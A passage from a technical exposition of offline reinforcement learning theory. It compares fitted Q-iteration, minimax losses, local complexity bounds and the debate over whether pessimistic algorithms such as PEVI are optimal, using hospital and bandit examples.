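In the example, two draws of the next state differ half the time. When they do, the correct values of the two states differ by 1, so the correction averages 1/4 and cancels the loss at the first step. The wrong values differ by 1/2, so the correction averages 1/16. The average corrected loss is 0 for the correct values and 1/32 for the wrong ones, which are the true Bellman errors.

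### What double samples make possible

Theorem 4.1 bounds the Bellman error of the candidate $\hat f$ that minimises the corrected loss. The bound depends on how easily the class can overfit, which Duan and colleagues measure by its Rademacher complexity. Draw $n$ data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from a distribution $\rho$ and flip a fair coin for each, so that $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The Rademacher complexity is

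$$\mathcal R_n^{\rho}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

The Rademacher complexity of a class is the average correlation between the coin flips and whichever function in the class fits them best. A class with a single function has a complexity of zero, because there is no other function to choose after seeing the flips. A class containing only the constants $+1$ and $-1$ has a complexity of about $0.8/\sqrt n$, while a class that can match any pattern of signs has a complexity of 1 however large $n$ is. For linear functions of $d$ features, with the paper's limits on their size, the complexity is at most $H\sqrt{2d/n}$.

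With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)-\mathcal E_{\min}\le c\,\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H(R_h+R'_h)+H^2\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}\Big],$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lowest Bellman error of any candidate in the class. $R_h$ is the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F_h$, the set of the candidates' functions for step $h$, on the states and actions in the data. $R'_h$ is the complexity of the state values that follow from the functions for the next step, on the next states in the data. This is the supervised kind of guarantee that Duan and colleagues wanted. It requires no coverage and no special structure in the decision process, and the class may be far from the true values. Coverage matters again only when Lemma 3.2 turns a small Bellman error into a good policy.

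Double samples are hard to collect in practice. A hospital, for example, would have to treat the same patient twice from exactly the same condition with the same dose. Collecting them is realistic only with a simulator or a system that can return to an earlier state, and offline RL is less necessary when a good simulator is available.

### Why ordinary data are not enough

Theorem 5.1 rules out an equally general guarantee for ordinary data, where each record has one next state. For any algorithm, any number of states $S$ and any sample size $n$, there is a process with a single action, and a class of just two candidates, for which

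$$\mathbb E[\mathcal E(\hat f)]-\mathcal E_{\min}\ge c'\min\big(1,\sqrt S/n\big),$$

where $c'$ is a positive constant and $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lower of the two candidates' Bellman errors. Forty yes-or-no test results are enough to define about a trillion states. With a million records per step, the excess error could then be of order 1. Double samples would bring it down to the order of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.001, regardless of the number of states.

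In the proof, the process moves from a start state to one of roughly $S$ middle states at random, and then to one of four final states, which we can picture as red or blue and round or square. In one version, half the middle states make red slightly more likely, by a relative amount $\varepsilon$, and the other half do the same for blue. In the other version, the middle states affect shape in the same way and don't affect color. One candidate's final values depend on color and the other's on shape, and both assign 1/2 to every middle state. If the middle states affect color, the color candidate has the wrong values for them and the shape candidate has the right ones, so the learner has to work out which version it faces.

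The opposite tendencies cancel in the overall frequencies of colors and shapes, so the learner has to compare pairs of records from the same middle state. The two outcomes in such a pair match slightly more often than chance. Among $n$ records there are about $n^2/(2S)$ such pairs, and the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ of them to detect the effect, so it needs about $\sqrt S/\varepsilon^2$ records to avoid an excess error of order $\varepsilon^2$. With double samples, every record from a middle state supplies a pair.

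Better coverage would not solve the problem. Duan and colleagues prove the result even when the data have exactly the distribution that the process produces ($C=1$) and the algorithm knows this distribution.

The theorem shows less about learning good policies, because its example has only one action, so every policy is the same and the suboptimality is always zero. Neither candidate is close to the true value function, since even the better one has a Bellman error of 1/6. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, had conjectured that efficient learning is impossible if the only assumption about the class is that it contains the optimal value function. That conjecture bears more directly on policies. Theorem 5.1 doesn't settle it, but shows that minimising Bellman error from ordinary data requires some further assumption.

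### Fitted Q-iteration

The usual further assumption is completeness, and the simplest algorithm that relies on it is fitted Q-iteration (FQI). This is value iteration with a regression at each step, much like PEVI without its penalty. Starting from the last step, FQI computes

$$\hat f_h=\arg\min_{f_h\in\mathcal F_h}\frac1n\sum\big(f_h(s,a)-r-V_{\hat f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2.$$

FQI fixes the next-step estimate $\hat f_{h+1}$ before choosing $\hat f_h$, so the variance term is the same for every choice of $\hat f_h$ and the bias disappears. In the two-step example, FQI first learns the values 0 and 1 and then averages them to get 1/2.

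Each regression can succeed only if the class contains a good approximation to its target, and that target depends on the estimate from the step after. Assumption 2 therefore requires that for every $f_{h+1}$ in $\mathcal F_{h+1}$, some $f_h$ in $\mathcal F_h$ is within a mean squared distance $\epsilon$ of $\mathbb B_hV_{f_{h+1}}$. Theorem 5.2 then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

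$$\mathcal E(\hat f)-\epsilon\le c\,\Big[\sum_{h=1}^HR_h+H^2\sqrt{\log(H/\delta)/n}\Big].$$

The proof treats $\hat f_{h+1}$ as fixed in each regression, which is valid if the records for different steps are independent. Records from the same patient's visits aren't independent, so a hospital with complete patient histories would need to use different patients' records for each visit, as in the data-splitting version of PEVI.

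Completeness is an unusual assumption because a richer class can violate it more badly. Suppose the class in the two-step example contains only the correct values, so $\epsilon=0$. Now add a candidate for the second step with values 0 and 0.6. Its average is 0.3, but the only function available for the first step is 1/2, so $\epsilon$ rises to 0.04. Restoring $\epsilon=0$ requires adding 0.3 to the first step's class. In a longer process, each addition may require more at all the earlier steps, and Duan and colleagues warn that the class could become extremely large.

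The much weaker assumption that the class contains the true value function isn't enough for this type of algorithm. Jiang and Xie describe a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy on a version of FQI that evaluates a fixed policy in a process without a final step. Its estimates can diverge even with infinite data and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true value function.

### The minimax loss

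A second algorithm keeps $\mathcal F$ small by introducing a separate helper class $\mathcal G$, whose only job is to estimate the unwanted variance. Its loss is

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{MM}}(f,g)=\frac1{nH}\sum\Big[\big(f_h(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2-\big(g_h(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

For each $f$, the algorithm finds the $g$ that makes this loss largest, which is the $g$ that best predicts the labels. The remaining squared error estimates the variance. The algorithm then chooses the $f$ with the smallest resulting loss. In the two-step example, the best $g$ equals 1/2 at the start and the true rewards at the second step. The loss is then 0 for the correct values and 1/32 for the wrong ones, the same as with double samples.

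Completeness now applies to the helper class $\mathcal G$, so for every $f_{h+1}$ in $\mathcal F_{h+1}$, $\mathcal G_h$ must contain a function within a mean squared distance $\epsilon$ of $\mathbb B_hV_{f_{h+1}}$ (Assumption 3). If $\mathcal G$ is too small, the algorithm counts some of the Bellman error as noise and underestimates it. Under Assumption 3, Theorem 5.4 gives the same bound as Theorem 4.1, plus $\epsilon$ and the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal G$. The learner can therefore compete with the best candidate in $\mathcal F$ without double samples, even if that candidate is poor.

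Chen and Jiang show that, for processes without a final step, if $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$ and FQI settles on a solution, that solution also minimises the minimax loss. FQI may instead oscillate forever, while the minimax problem still has a solution, though it can be hard to find. Jiang and Xie note that there is a formula for linear functions, but that it's less clear whether the problem is tractable for neural networks.

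### Faster rates from local complexity

Ordinary Rademacher complexity is pessimistic about overfitting because it counts every function in the class, including those that the data quickly rule out. The local version counts only functions near the best one, $f^\dagger$:

$$\mathcal R_n^{\rho}\big(\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E_\rho[(f-f^\dagger)^2]\le r\}\big).$$

For linear functions with $d$ features and $n$ records, the complexity of a neighborhood of radius $r$ is at most $\sqrt{2rd/n}$. A smaller neighborhood leaves less room for overfitting, which justifies shrinking the neighborhood further. With 60 features and 12,000 records, a radius of 1 gives a bound of 0.1, and using 0.1 as the next radius gives a bound of about 0.03. Repeating this step brings the radius down to the critical radius $r^*$, where the bound equals the radius. Solving $r=\sqrt{2rd/n}$ gives $r^*=2d/n$, or 0.01 here.

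Theorem 5.3 applies this idea to FQI:

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\le\epsilon+c\sqrt{\epsilon\Delta}+c\Delta,\qquad\Delta=H\sum_{h=1}^Hr_h^*+H^2\frac{\log(H/\delta)}n.$$

For linear functions with no misspecification ($\epsilon=0$), the local analysis gives a bound on the Bellman error of order $H^2d/n$, ignoring logarithms, whereas Theorem 5.2 gives $H^2\sqrt{d/n}$ for the same algorithm. Lemma 3.2 bounds suboptimality using the square root of the Bellman error, so the local analysis gives a suboptimality bound that falls as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n^{1/4}$. To halve the bound, a hospital with 10,000 records per visit would need 40,000 under the local analysis and 160,000 under Theorem 5.2.

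Misspecification limits how far the bound on suboptimality can fall. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, ten visits and $C=4$, the bound never falls below 0.4, however many records there are.

Duan and colleagues also calculate the critical radius for other classes. If the value functions use only $s$ of the $d$ features, and the features are Gaussian and not too strongly correlated, the radius is of order $s\log d/n$. With five relevant features out of 10,000, $s\log d$ is about 46, far less than 10,000, even though the learner doesn't know which five matter. For kernel methods, the radius shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$ if the kernel's eigenvalues decay exponentially, and more slowly if they decay polynomially.

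Theorem 5.5 gives a similar fast rate for the minimax algorithm, but it also requires Assumption 4, an extra coverage condition. The data must cover wherever any policy could lead, both from the states and actions recorded at each step and from the recorded next states followed by a random action. Suppose the records for visit 3 include severely ill patients transferred from another hospital, whose condition no policy would produce in the hospital's own patients. All-policy coverage concerns only paths from the usual starting state, so it doesn't require data on them, but Assumption 4 requires data on what would happen to them under every later course of treatment.

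The proof uses this condition to show that a candidate whose Bellman error is close to the minimum must also be close to the best candidate at every step. Duan and colleagues conjecture that a bound based on the separate local complexities of $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ needs this condition. They also prove Theorem C.1, which doesn't need it but uses the local complexity of the whole minimax loss. That complexity is harder to calculate for most classes, but it is manageable for finite ones, where the theorem recovers the sharp rate that Chen and Jiang had already proved.

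## Is pessimism optimal, and what became of both papers?

In the abstract of the PEVI paper, Ying Jin and colleagues call pessimism "not only provably efficient but also minimax optimal". An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other algorithm has a smaller worst-case loss, usually up to a constant factor. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which problems are included in the worst case and how loss is measured. Later papers differ on both points and reach different conclusions.

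### The lower bound

Theorem 4.7 states that for any algorithm there are a linear MDP, a starting state and a compliant dataset for which

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;x)}{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[u_h]}\right]\ge c,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $u_h$ is the width from PEVI's penalty. The loss therefore can't always be much smaller than the total width along the best policy's path.

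The proof uses processes with three states. In hospital terms, every patient starts in the same state, and the doctor chooses one of at least three doses. The patient then either recovers or doesn't. Recovered patients earn a reward of 1 at each of the remaining $H-1$ visits, the others earn nothing, and later doses make no difference. In one version, the first dose leads to recovery with probability $p^*$ and all the others with a lower probability $p$. In the other, the second dose is the best. The learner has to infer from the records which version produced them.

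Suppose the records contain 100 patients on each of these two doses, with $p=0.5$ and $p^*=0.55$. The better dose produces five more recoveries on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about seven. A learner that picks the dose with more recoveries is wrong about 24% of the time. With ten visits, each mistake adds $9\times0.05=0.45$ to the loss, so the expected loss is about 0.11.

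More records would make this pair of processes easier to tell apart, but the proof can use a pair with closer probabilities. If $p^*-p$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of patients on each dose, the chance of a mistake stays about the same. The loss and the total width are then both of order $H/\sqrt n$, so their ratio stays above a constant.

PEVI's upper bound is $2\beta$ times the total width, so the two bounds match only up to a factor of $\beta$, which was at least 600 in the earlier example with 60 features and ten visits. Ying Jin and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but the theorem doesn't support their further claim that no other policy can do better with the same data. The theorem concerns a dataset built to be hard, and even there it leaves room for better guarantees. It also applies equally to pessimistic, greedy and optimistic algorithms, so it can't show by itself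 that pessimism is the best of the three.

### A challenge from bandits

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the three approaches directly, and name the pessimism paper among the claims they challenge. They study bandits, where there is one state and one decision. Action $i$ has a true mean $\mu_i$, an average reward $\hat\mu_i$ in the data and a fixed number of records $n_i$. They consider every rule that picks the action with the largest

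$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule of the kind that online learners use to explore.

A short calculation shows how the rules differ. Choose $b$ large enough that, with high probability, every average is within $b/\sqrt{n_i}$ of its true mean, and let $\alpha$ lie between $-b$ and $b$. If the best action has mean $\mu^*$ and $n^*$ records, and the rule picks action $i$, then

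$$\mu^*-\mu_i\le\frac{b+\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}+\frac{b-\alpha}{\sqrt{n^*}}.$$

The first term vanishes when $\alpha=-b$, so only the records of the best action matter, and the second vanishes when $\alpha=b$, so only the records of the chosen action matter. The greedy rule needs enough records of both. But for any $\alpha$, the loss is at most $2b/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the rarest action.

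Xiao and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. All these rules are therefore minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. When the counts are fixed, the least-sampled action may be the best one or a bad one, and no rule can do well in both cases.

The two-action example shows how much this matters. Action A has a mean of 0.5 and action B a mean of 0. Originally A had 400 records and B had one. Now swap the counts, so that the better action is the rare one, and adjust each average by $2/\sqrt N$ in the pessimistic or optimistic direction:

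| Rule | Picks A when A has 400 records | Picks A when A has one record |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 99% | 8% |
| Greedy | 69% | 69% |
| Optimistic | 8% | 99% |

Pessimism does as badly in the swapped example as optimism did in the original. PEVI's guarantee still holds, but it is useless here because it only bounds the loss by 4, and the largest possible loss is 0.5.

### Can any rule be best on every problem?

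Since the worst case doesn't separate the rules, one could ask for an algorithm that comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss on each problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists, even when it is compared only with algorithms whose worst case is near-optimal. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems, each with two actions. On each problem, a rule biased towards the better action does extremely well. Any single algorithm must fall far behind the biased rule on at least one of the problems, and the ratio of their losses grows exponentially with $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$.

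They describe this as arbitrarily larger regret (another word for loss), but it is the ratio between two losses that grows without limit, and both can be tiny. With 400 records of each action, the problems in the proof have one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and even the unbiased greedy rule picks the wrong one with a probability of about $10^{-45}$. The theorem rules out a definition of optimality that works well for online bandits. For a hospital choosing a rule, the swapped example is much stronger evidence, because the rules differ there by almost half a point of expected reward.

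Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to prefer pessimism in many cases. Suppose a randomly chosen subset of the actions has unlimited records and each other action has one. Pessimism does well if the subset contains a good action. Optimism needs the subset to contain all the actions worse than some good one, which is much less likely. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, their upper bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, that guaranteed share falls to half. In their simulations, pessimism was the best of the three rules on a larger share of problems as the number of actions increased, although they could construct problems with 100 actions where optimism won.

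The random subset is an assumption about how people collect data. Competent doctors would probably record good treatments more often than bad ones, which would favor pessimism even more. Records from a hospital that had used mostly poor treatments would favor it less.

### Why the two papers' theorems are compatible

Xiao and colleagues' first comparison counts every loss equally, whereas Ying Jin and colleagues' theorem divides the loss by the total width along the best policy's path. A loss therefore counts for less when the data contain little information about that policy.

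Xiao and colleagues propose a similar criterion for bandits, which divides the loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. This difficulty is roughly $1/\sqrt{n^*}$, which is 0.05 in the original example and 1 in the swapped one. Dividing by it leaves the pessimistic rule's expected loss in the swapped example at 0.46, but raises the optimistic rule's equal loss in the original to 9.2. The greedy rule loses about 0.15 in both examples, which becomes 3.1 in the original. Under this criterion, pessimism has by far the best worst case over the two examples.

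This holds more generally. Xiao and colleagues prove that the weighted loss of the pessimistic rule is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ records in total, provided the penalty grows slowly with $n$. For the greedy and optimistic rules, they find sequences of datasets along which the weighted loss divided by $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows without limit. Theorem 4.7 lacks this comparison between algorithms.

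Whether the weighting is right depends on the purpose. It penalizes a learner only lightly for missing a good treatment that doctors hardly ever tried, but more heavily for missing one with plenty of records. That is sensible for a hospital that wants to avoid untested treatments. It would suit a drug company less if it were looking for a neglected compound to test further, since a wrong choice would waste only one more trial.

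### Single-policy coverage as an assumption

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) judge pessimism more favorably by restricting the problems instead of weighting them. They assume single-policy coverage of the best policy and call its coefficient $C^*$. If an expert who always acts optimally produced the records, $C^*=1$. In a bandit, $C^*$ can be as low as one divided by the best action's share of the records, so it is about 1.0025 in the original example and 401 in the swapped one. Capping $C^*$ at a small value excludes the case where pessimism does badly.

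The greedy rule can fail even under this assumption. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example where the best action dominates the data and always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so some rarely tried action may well have a perfect record by chance. They also prove that for any number of records from 500 upwards, there is a bandit whose best action makes up more than 90% of the data, but on which the greedy rule's expected loss is at least 0.29. The pessimistic rule's loss shrinks as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ records, up to logarithmic factors, and using the rule doesn't require knowing $C^*$. When $C^*$ is at least 2, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

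When $C^*$ is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and copying the most common action works better. If the best action has an 80% share, this rule fails with a probability below one in a billion after 100 records. A pessimistic rule with a very large penalty also picks the most common action, because the penalty outweighs the average rewards. But such a penalty is too large for datasets with a higher $C^*$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their penalty is optimal in both ranges.

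Surprisingly, this difficulty disappears in problems that still have one decision but at least two possible starting states. There, pessimism is optimal over the whole range of $C^*$, up to logarithms. With $S$ states, its loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}N}+\frac SN.$$

The first term vanishes for expert data, so the loss falls as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. The second term covers states where the best action never appears in the data.

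For longer decision processes, they left a gap between the upper and lower bounds. They study processes with no last visit, where a reward $t$ visits from now counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten visits when $\gamma=0.9$. Their upper bound required more records than their lower bound by a factor of the effective horizon squared, which is 100 in this case. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues closed this gap in 2024 with a penalty based on the estimated variance of the next state's value. To bring the loss below $\varepsilon$, their algorithm needs a number of records of order

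$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

and no algorithm can need substantially fewer in the worst case. With 20 states, $C^*=2$, an effective horizon of ten and $\varepsilon=1$, this is about 40,000 records in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of available doses doesn't appear in the formula at all. For processes small enough to write as a table, this result gives pessimism a much firmer claim to optimality than Theorem 4.7 did.

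### Pessimism about the starting value only

PEVI lowers its estimate at every state and action, which can be more pessimistic than the data justify. Suppose a policy leads to one of two equally likely states, and we can tell from the data that one is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. Either state could be worth 0, so an algorithm that lowers both estimates to 0 values the policy at 0. But the policy is worth 1/2 whichever state is worth 1. If another policy is certain to earn 0.3, the algorithm will wrongly prefer it.

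*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Tengyang Xie and colleagues, avoids this by applying pessimism only to the value at the start. For each policy $\pi$, the algorithm collects all the functions in its class that have a small estimated Bellman error for that policy. It takes the lowest starting value that any of them gives, and then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

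$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

Here $\mathcal F_\pi$ is the set of functions that pass the test and $s_0$ is the starting state. The Bellman error estimate has the same form as the minimax loss of Duan, Chi Jin and Li, with one class used for both the candidates and the helpers. The algorithm combines the main ideas of the two 2021 papers, although the estimate is older than both.

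When the value functions are linear and there are few actions, Xie and colleagues reduce the number of records required by PEVI's original guarantee by a factor of order $d$, the number of features. With 60 features, their bound requires roughly one sixtieth as many records. Splitting the data reduces the dependence on $d$ by a similar factor, but worsens the dependence on the horizon. Their method also works with general function classes, whereas Ying Jin and colleagues work out explicit penalties only for linear functions and kernel methods. Because the data always cover the policy that produced them, the learned policy can't be much worse than that policy if the assumptions hold.

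The assumptions differ from PEVI's and are stronger in some respects. The class must contain a good approximation to the value function of every policy under consideration, and it must be complete for each of those policies. The records must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas PEVI allows doctors to change their approach as results come in. Xie and colleagues measure coverage by how much larger a function's Bellman error can be on the policy's own path than on the data. This can be a weaker requirement than a bounded ratio of probabilities, since gaps in the data don't matter if no function in the class has a larger error there.

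The main drawback is computation, because the algorithm has to evaluate every policy separately. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that improves one policy step by step, but its guarantee is weaker. With $n$ records, its error bound falls as $n^{-1/5}$ in general and as $n^{-1/3}$ for linear functions, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the main algorithm. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as many records in general and eight times as many for linear functions, compared with four times as many for the main algorithm.

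### How later work treats the two papers

Other researchers responded to the pessimism paper within months. In March 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues noted that their algorithm resembled PEVI, but objected that the earlier analysis did not specify how the loss depends on coverage. They used their coefficient $C^*$ to express that dependence.

By November 2026, pessimism was central to the textbook account of offline RL. Chen and colleagues build their chapter on the subject around it, and say that the chapter's main algorithm draws on ideas from Ying Jin and colleagues and from Rashidinejad and colleagues. They credit both papers with algorithms and analyses based on single-policy coverage, and credit Liu and colleagues with the earlier insight that the data may need to cover only the target policy. Like the 2025 review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement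 Learning with Structures*, they recommend a penalty based on variance rather than PEVI's original penalty.

The monograph's historical notes on offline RL don't mention the paper by Duan, Chi Jin and Li. The omission is weak evidence about that paper's influence, because the monograph deals mainly with tables of states and actions, while the paper studies general classes of functions.

Chen and colleagues also note that statisticians have applied pessimism in medicine, to rules that choose treatments for individual patients and to plans that adjust treatment over time. The same reasoning applies to learning from human preferences, which developers use to train language models. Suppose people compare a model's answers with a reference answer. One type of answer wins 300 of 400 comparisons, and another wins both of its two. A greedy system chooses the second type, based on win rate alone.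 With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use for bandits, at 95% confidence, the lower bound on the win rate is about 0.68 for the first type and zero for the second, so a pessimistic system chooses the first.

However, pessimism doesn't help if the lowest plausible reward is zero for every candidate. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a new question and each gets a single rating, good or bad. Half of all answers are strong and get a good rating 80% of the time, while the rest get one 20% of the time. The same penalty then puts the lower bound at zero for all ten answers. A system that ranks them by this bound ignores the useful information in the ratings and can only choose at random, for an average quality of 0.5. A greedy system picks an answer with a good rating, for an average quality of about 0.68. PEVI has the same weakness when its penalties are so large that truncation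 sets every estimate to zero.
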